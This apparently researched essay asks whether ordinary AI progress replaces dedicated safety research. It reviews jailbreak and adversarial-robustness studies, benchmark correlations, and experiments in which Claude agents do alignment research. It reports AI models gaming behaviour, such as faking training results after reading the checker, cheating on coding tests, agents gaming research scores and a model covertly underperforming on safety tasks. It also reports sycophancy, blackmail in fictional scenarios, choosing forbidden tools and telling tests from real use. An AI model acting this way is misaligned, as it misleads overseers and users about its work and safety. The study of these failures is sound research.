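An *adversarial input* is an input designed to make a model fail. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, several of them at Google, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify an image. They were studying how networks behave, not trying to prevent a catastrophe. Their discovery led to a large academic field, whose researchers had motives ranging from computer security to curiosity.

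The field's most durable defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model while they train it. For an image x with the correct label y, they choose the model's weights w to minimise the average value of

max L(w, x + d, y)

where L is the model's error and the maximum is over every change d smaller than some fixed limit. In other words, they train the model on the worst small change they can find. Most other defences did not last. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine that a leading conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partially.

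This decade of work helped less with language models than one might expect. A limit on the size of d makes sense for images, but a *jailbreak*, a message that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, can be any text. Attack methods transferred better than defences. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety among others, used open-weight models to search automatically for strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. Researchers also learned from the earlier work to let an attacker study a defence before judging it. In 2025 a group that included Carlini tested 12 recently published defences for language models this way, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

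Dedicated safety teams have had more success by adding barriers around the model. In early 2025 Anthropic described separate classifiers that screen both what users ask and what the model writes, to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. They cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But a determined person can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 89%. A low average rate may be good enough for a company that wants to avoid embarrassment, but not when a single success could do enormous harm. The need to meet this stricter standard leaves room for dedicated researchers even in a field that outsiders dominate.

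The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it had tested, though for some systems the time experts needed to find them had risen from minutes to hours. OpenAI's instruction training in 2026 made its model better at ignoring malicious commands, but Pachocki still describes this general approach as effective in the average case and sometimes brittle in situations that training doesn't cover.

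Most of this work on robustness would have happened even if no one had worried about severe risk, because security researchers found the problem interesting and companies need products that strangers cannot hijack. Safety researchers probably sped up work on the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Mainstream research therefore came closer to replacing dedicated safety research in robustness than in the other cases, although the results there are also the least certain despite a great deal of effort.

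### How far the four cases support Pachocki

*Intertwined* could mean that safety methods need general AI progress, or that general progress needs safety methods. Human feedback fits both meanings, since it did little for language models until they improved, and then it helped turn them into products. Monitoring of written reasoning needed reasoning models, but the models would have sold without it. Interpretability has benefited from open weights, better network designs and AI assistants, but has so far contributed much less to general progress. Robustness fits worst, because attackers could still beat most new defences in 2025 despite enormous gains in general capabilities after 2013.

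Pachocki's claim is therefore about right for the examples he chose, but too strong as a rule. He also works for a company that benefits if people believe safety requires building more capable models, which is a reason to check his examples. But in the same essay, he argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Even where the claim is true, it does not settle whether outside progress makes the next safety researcher more valuable. With human feedback, outside progress first made safety researchers more valuable by providing models on which the method worked, then made them less valuable when companies took over the ordinary work of improving it. A researcher who arrives between those two points can achieve the most. But she has to guess when that will be, and even Christiano, who knew the subject as well as anyone, misjudged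 the model size his more ambitious methods would need by a factor of 100.

The four cases are also a biased sample, because all of them involve methods that people remember. Suppose safety researchers try 40 methods, half of which depend on mainstream progress. Four of the dependent methods work, and companies put them into products. Two of the independent methods also work, but no product uses them and few people hear about them. A history of famous methods would include the four successes that depended on mainstream progress but miss the other two successes and the 34 failures. It would make safety research look more productive and more dependent on the mainstream than it was.

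A fairer sample would start from a list of problems written before the results were known. One candidate is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that Christiano's team cited the following year. It set out five problems. One was how to supervise a system when human feedback is expensive, which led fairly directly to the work on RLHF. Two others were how a system can explore safely and how it can avoid damaging side effects, and neither has produced a method prominent enough to include in a set of case histories.

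## Whether more capable models score better on safety tests

Researchers can give the same safety test to dozens of AI models and see whether the more capable ones score higher. If they do, ordinary progress will probably keep raising scores and so replace some of the dedicated work on whatever the test measures. If they don't, somebody has to work on the problem separately.

A researcher whose method removes half of a model's failures achieves less when ordinary progress leaves fewer of them. But newer models can also fail more often, in which case her method achieves more. If today's models fail a safety test 40% of the time, her method lowers the failure rate by 20 percentage points, but if the next models fail 60% of the time, it will lower the rate by 30.

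### How *Safetywashing* compared safety with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for a wide range of *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first needed a single measure of capability. They took 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled the scores on each to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

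capability score = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_12 z_12

Here z_1 is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, and w_1 is that benchmark's weight. The combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.

Next they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. It compares the order of the models on the two measures. If there are n models without ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

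ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result, ρ, is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, ρ is 0.8.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

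| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Answering in ways people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Social bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
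| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks studied largely tracked capability. Training compute, which could be estimated for 21 of the 26 models, mostly had similar correlations with the safety scores.

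It is hard to guess from a benchmark's description which group it will fall into. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but did not behave more ethically in the games. The formula used to measure a property can also matter, as it does for calibration. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated and have a root mean square calibration error of 0. In its simplest form, the Brier score gives them 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, because it also improves when a model is right more often.

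Some of the correlations are less informative than they seem. WMDP lowers a model's safety score for each dangerous question it answers correctly, so models that know more will almost inevitably do worse. GPQA and QuALITY are on the list because researchers use them to study *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The interesting result in such a study is how much a method helps the supervisor, which a model's raw score doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues reply that the evaluations in use did not separate oversight from general ability, and that many of the methods developed with these datasets in effect raised capability.

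### Truthfulness, honesty and flattery

Among early language models, larger ones did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more of the misconceptions in their training data. The trend reversed in later models. Whether more capable models score better or worse on a safety test can therefore depend on which generation of models one tests.

TruthfulQA also doesn't test for lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for it by first giving each model a task that pressures it to state something false, then asking it neutral questions about the same fact. It treats the answer the model gives consistently without pressure as the model's belief, and counts a lie if the earlier statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of beliefs and at −0.60 with honesty.

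The second figure may exaggerate how much dishonesty grows with scale. A model could count as lying about a fact only if it had a consistent belief about it, so models that knew less had fewer chances to lie. But the figure is not evidence that models become honest simply by knowing more.

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. Early tests by Perez and colleagues, recounted in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Newer results are mixed. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested two models on 100 hard mathematics problems with wrong hints. GPT-5.1 gave in to the hint on 8% of the problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 never did. On easier problems, however, GPT-3.5 gave in 24% to 32% of the time.

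*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), which appears to use the same data, suggests that a model needs some ability to justify a wrong hint in order to follow it. GPT-3.5 could not do this on the hard problems, so it seemed to resist the hints when it only lacked the ability to justify them. In its eight failures, GPT-5.1 typically worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hinted answer anyway.

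*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a strong trend in the other direction among small open-weight models that score pictures of fantasy characters. Larger models were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size, although the reported significance level implies that only six models were tested. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested six models, and found no sign that more capable models resisted pressure better. OpenAI's o3 gave in 18% of the time and GPT-4.1 13%, but GPT-4.1 already judged statements true so often that it had little room to agree more. So it is unclear whether ordinary progress reduces sycophancy, and the answer probably depends on how hard the questions are for the model.

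### Resistance to attack

The jailbreak results in *Safetywashing* did not settle whether size itself makes a model easier to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested this more directly and found that, without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Adversarial training became more effective as models grew, but doubling the computing used by both attackers and defenders still favored attackers.

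Tests on newer models also show only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models' GPQA scores with how often attacks on them succeeded, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company has put into them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across 13 models, when contestants tried to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in the material the agents were reading.

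Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability by combining scores on GPQA and MMLU, a general knowledge test. The combined score had a correlation of 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. When they expanded the group to 41 models, the correlation rose to 0.34. That could be an early sign that ordinary progress has begun to help models resist jailbreaks, but the uncertainty is large enough that the correlation may not have changed.

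Reasoning models, which can spend more or less computing on each answer, are one kind of mainstream progress that does seem to help safety directly. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of computing without telling them which level they faced. The model was clearly weakest at the lowest level. This is better evidence than most of the correlations, because the training was the same at every level. But attackers can use better models too, and Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that automated attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker.

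*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It did not calculate a correlation, and its conclusion rests mainly on two benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. In one of them, hidden instructions hijacked a GPT-4 agent about 24% of the time and some open models without safety training more than 80% of the time, while models with such training did much better. These results are stronger evidence that targeted training works than that capability makes no difference.

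### Cheating, and lying about the work

*Reward hacking* means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts. The models completed between 76% and 89% of the tasks and cheated at rates from 0% to 13.9%.

Some of the cheating involved false reports of what the model had done. One task required a model to train a small AI system and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the trained system, and submitted made-up but plausible results with an empty file. The most common kind of cheating, at 31% of cases, was skipping required steps, often by faking the output of earlier ones.

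In Thaman's figures, the rank correlation between completing tasks and cheating is only about 0.06. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed many tasks and never cheated on the standard versions. Without those two models, the correlation is about 0.59, and more successful models tend to cheat more. Whether capability seems to increase cheating or have no effect on it therefore depends on whether one company's newest models are included.

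*ImpossibleBench* (2025) shows a similar split. It sets coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they improved, but could not rule out that they would still cheat on harder tasks. This is a real concern because all 13 models Thaman tested cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, including the two that had not cheated before.

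Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming projects with visible tests, and withheld other tests that combined the same features. They defined reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. The gap was smaller for more capable models, though it never reached zero. But an honest, unskilled programmer will also pass simple tests and fail complicated ones, so the gap partly measures skill. The gap also grew with project size, so the two trends may cancel out if people give better models larger projects.

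*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A single correlation between capability and reward hacking would therefore mean little, even with many more models.

Two studies of more serious misconduct found no consistent trend either. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capability and avoiding such misconduct was −0.44 among 21 models, but only −0.16 among 40. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) offered agents a permitted tool that kept failing and a forbidden one that would finish the job, then put them under pressures such as a shortage of time. It describes general capability as largely unrelated to the tendency to choose the forbidden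 tool.

### What the correlations mix together

All of the correlations across companies' models are confounded, because companies decide both how capable to make their models and how much safety training to give them. Suppose each doubling of training compute lowers a safety score by 5 points, but companies with twice the compute also do enough extra safety training to raise it by 10. Larger models would then score higher, and scale would appear to make them safer even though it lowers the score.

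Comparisons of closely related models suggest that training strongly affects safety scores. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated on 13.9% of Thaman's tasks, while V3 cheated on 0.6%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five families of models through their training stages. Every base model already deferred to claims in its prompt. The base models largely did not drop a correct answer because the user objected, but every model did so after further training. Wang and colleagues also found that, within companies, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for misconduct and 0.26 for jailbreaks.

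*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that better general performance went with fewer successful attacks across 10 models in 10 languages, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after adjusting for each model's average and each language's average. Nearly all of the apparent link came from some models being better overall and some languages being easier overall.

Companies do some safety training to please customers, which counts as mainstream progress, and some because of the dedicated safety researchers on their staff. Estimating how far mainstream progress replaces dedicated work requires separating these two kinds of training, as well as separating scale from safety training. A correlation between capability and safety scores across released models reflects both kinds, so even a strong correlation may overstate how well models would score if the dedicated researchers left.

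Small samples also make these correlations unreliable. Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. *ELBench* (2026), a test of AI for education, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only nine models.

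The tests themselves may also mislead:

- AISI warns that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. If more capable models are better at this and behave well only when tested, their scores will rise without their becoming safer. Tests for deceptive alignment face this problem most directly, though ordinary tests still catch some faults, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved.
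- A weak model can look safe by failing. One of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined gives a model credit for safety when it attempts something harmful and doesn't manage it.
- Small details can change the result. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the forbidden tool 15.8% of the time when the tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless one, although the warnings about it were the same.

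Most benchmarks are too small to measure the risk of rare disasters. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A correlation between capability and safety scores that is based on common failures is therefore weak evidence about whether progress will also prevent rare ones.

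### Choosing a research topic

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that larger models will probably solve and work on those that will persist or get worse. This advice is sensible if the benchmark measures the right thing and the trend continues. It also gives researchers a useful baseline, which is the improvement expected from the next ordinary model. If a method raises a score by 5 points and that model will raise it by 10, the method has brought the improvement forward by at most a few months.

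A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something important. Misunderstanding an instruction could cause a serious accident, and more capable models probably misunderstand less. Such a benchmark can also be a fair way to compare two safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, but they doubt that people will keep the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because making the model more capable is an easier way to get a better score.

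A strong correlation also doesn't mean that progress will be fast enough, because Spearman's formula uses only the models' rankings. If five increasingly capable models pass a safety test 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% of the time, the correlation with capability is a perfect 1, but the most capable model still fails 36% of the time. A researcher should check how fast the score rises and whether it will reach a safe level before people rely on the models for dangerous work.

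A low correlation with capability does not make a topic worth choosing either. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation of about 0, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

The correlations also cannot show whether outside progress makes a safety method work better. Suppose a small model and a large one both fail a test 40% of the time, so capability has no correlation with safety. If a researcher's method lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points in the small model and 20 in the large one, progress has doubled the value of her work. To find this out, she has to test the method on models of different sizes, as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* did with adversarial training. In that study, greater size made adversarial training work better but could not reliably replace it.

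## Experiments in which AI systems do safety research

Giving a safety researcher's work to a general-purpose AI model is the most direct way to learn how mainstream progress affects that work. Researchers at Anthropic did this twice in 2026. They chose the problems and built the set-up, and versions of Claude, the company's commercial model, did the research.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

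One way to study scalable oversight is *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model represents human supervisors and a stronger model represents an AI system that knows more than they do. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the task is to train the strong model on those labels without teaching it the mistakes.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The main dataset asked a model to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

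PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's score, S is the strong model's score after training with the weak teacher's help, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 then means the strong model scores 64.6% with the teacher's help, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

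Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, sharing their code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents had more time than the people, started with the people's code, and could invent new methods, while the people only tuned published ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so some of their final score may come from repeated attempts at the same test.

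Testing the agents' methods on new datasets is a fairer check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was about twice what people had achieved on that task. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise, and they suspect that they used too crude a way of reading the model's preferences. They identify the method as one that had scored 0.78, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also called it the most effective one. Nobody has therefore shown that the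 winning method, which scored 0.97, fails at that scale. Wen and colleagues also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, which is a reason to expect more failures of this kind.

A small amount of human direction made a large difference. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of just under 0.7, almost three times the human result. A few lines of text therefore seem to have added more than a quarter of the final score. More direction did not help, because a fixed workflow stopped the agents from running quick tests of an idea before committing to it.

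### Fixing ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment closer to the everyday work of a safety team. The experiment covered ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. After each attempt, which took about half an hour of training, the agents looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

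Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the share of the safety gap that a method closed was

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

where 1 is a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that neglects one of the benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%.

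The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which is more accurate because all ten failures already had public benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven failures. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the six human proposals averaged 20%. But this compares the best of about 150 attempts in each run with the average of single attempts, which would favor the agents even if their ideas were no better than people's. For example, if each idea were equally likely to close any share of the gap from 0% to 80%, single ideas would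 average 40%, and the best of 150 would average more than 79%.

Anthropic reports that on deception, Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. The difference was larger elsewhere. Against jailbreaks, for example, Claude's best method closed 67% of the gap, while the best human proposal closed 10%.

People also had no chance to test and improve their ideas, whereas an agent whose method failed could fix it within the hour. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and on three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed this check and improved safety.

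Even so, being able to try 150 ideas is an advantage, and it is cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is, so Chen and colleagues tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that uses AI to hold long conversations with a model and look for bad behaviour. The gains were therefore not just luck, though nobody tested whether they would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

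Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced these figures. It was also only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on a general capability index. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could align a much more capable successor.

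In both experiments, some agents tried to game the scoring, so other AI systems or people had to check how the agents got their results.

### What the agents replaced

A research problem is *outcome-gradable* if an automatic score can show whether a proposed solution worked. Both experiments used such problems. Another example is writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Anthropic says that it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

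On these problems, the agents took over proposing fixes, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what to try next. In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 runs a starting method that one of the human researchers had proposed, and let the agents abandon it if they found something better. These runs did about as well as 30 others that received no such idea.

Hints helped a great deal in the April experiment, but they were vague and mainly stopped nine agents from all doing the same thing. The August agents had less need for such hints because they began with a survey of earlier research, which gave them plenty of ideas to choose from.

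That research came mostly from people. About 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on a single published technique. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, which ran each version only once, the agents closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. The agents may therefore gain little from one more researcher's idea for fixing a known failure, even though they gain a lot from the field's past publications.

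People still decided what the agents should try to achieve. They chose the ten failures, checked that the benchmarks were sound, limited how much a method could reduce a model's general ability, and wrote the rules about training data. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Their deception benchmarks test for lies told under pressure and might not detect a deceptively aligned model.

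In the forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) adds that some questions are hard to score at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good metrics.

### How well AI does the remaining work

Wen and colleagues' prediction matters for the value of safety researchers only if people are better than AI at designing measures. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They asked an AI agent to create benchmarks for other AI research agents and revise each one ten times, and they varied how much direction a person gave at the start.

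In one case, the person wanted a test of whether an AI can tell if a scientific paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The table shows three models' scores on the finished benchmarks. A lower score means a harder test. The agent did not use the last two models' results when it revised its work.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own topic) | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
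| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Detailed human direction made the benchmark much more useful, because a test on which every model scores 90 can't show which model is better. A benchmark can also be hard just because its tasks are impossible, so five AI judges checked each version for faults, such as tasks that gave away their own answers.

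Detailed direction helped less on a second benchmark, which tested the ability to avoid research ideas that had already failed. Opus 5 still scored 84.4 on it. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the version without human direction was a single run. Both benchmarks tested research skill, and a good test for deception may be harder to write. Li and colleagues expect people's advantage to change as models improve.

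Choosing how to investigate an open question is another part of the remaining work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent. One question, from researchers at AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

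The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach.

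These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems, so the result is not due to one model's quirks. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

A much larger experiment, described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, found a similar weakness. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents each produced a study, on topics that included interpretability and the training of language models. People chose only the broad themes. In a blind comparison with recent papers by people, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. About 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept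 or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

Safety research can be useful without being novel. For example, a careful variation on an old method would be valuable if it reduced sycophancy. But the figures suggest that a thousand more agents would mostly add work on problems people have already defined.

### Judging the results

AI systems can also produce more research than people can check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that this could lead a company to release a dangerous model by mistake, even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Their argument depends on the difference between *crisp* tasks, which have clear standards of success, and *fuzzy* ones, on which experts may disagree. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but they are much less reliable at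 judging what a set of experiments implies about a future model.

Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research involves more of these hard judgements than capability research. A company can directly measure whether a model has become better at programming, but it cannot safely measure whether a very capable model would cause a disaster. For that, it has to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much that evidence means.

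Combining the evidence is especially difficult because studies can share mistakes. Suppose ten studies find no sign that a model is dangerous, and each had a 30% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and miss the danger because of it, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 10%. Copies of one AI model share weights and training data, so their studies are more likely to share mistakes than studies by different people.

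Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also make errors of judgement, but they expect AI errors to be harder to catch. They expect this partly because developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people overlook. The two Anthropic experiments do not test this prediction, because they used benchmarks to judge which methods had worked. frmsaul cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks, which is already some reason for caution.

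### How the unautomated part limits progress

Suppose a safety project takes 100 days of work. Proposing and testing fixes takes 70, and choosing the problem, designing the measures and judging the results take the other 30. If AI makes the first part s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/s)

With s = 10, the 70 days of testing shrink to 7 and the project takes 37 days, making it 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did the testing instantly, the project would still take 30 days, making it only 3.3 times as fast.

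Automation also changes which improvements are worth making:

| Improvement | Time saved before automation | Time saved when testing is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cut proposing and testing by a third | 23% | 6% |
| Cut choosing, designing and judging by a third | 10% | 27% |

How automating safety research affects the value of another researcher depends on her skills. Suppose a team of ten has seven people who test fixes and three who design measures and judge results, all fully occupied. Hiring a fourth person to design measures and judge results would not produce more projects, because the testers could not keep up. If AI did all the testing, the same hire would raise the team's output by a third, but a new hire who could only test fixes would add almost nothing.

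If all ten people can do both kinds of work, the team completes 3.3 times as many projects once AI does the testing. An eleventh such person would still raise output by a tenth. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of projects, her marginal value does not change, as with the coding assistant. If progress grows with the square root, her marginal value rises by about 83%.

The 70/30 split may also change. If people have to check ten times as many proposed fixes, judging could take longer. If the 30 days grew to 45, the project would take 52 days and be 1.9 times as fast as at the start. Better AI could also shorten the 30 days. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents on problems that are not outcome-gradable. If agents did half of the 30 days' work in negligible time, the project would take 22 days.

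OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. The figures cover all of OpenAI's research, so the division of work between agents and people could be different for safety research.

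In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI companies to automate both alignment and capability experiments without special effort from safety researchers, because the two take largely the same skills to run. He thinks this makes it more important to decide which quantities the experiments should measure and improve. He would also like to automate some of that conceptual work, but expects it to be harder, because there is no clear signal of whether a theoretical idea is progress.

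## What AI companies do about safety for their own reasons

AI companies' publications give some idea of which safety work they choose to do. Better evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had to respond after its own models broke into another company's systems.

### What companies publish

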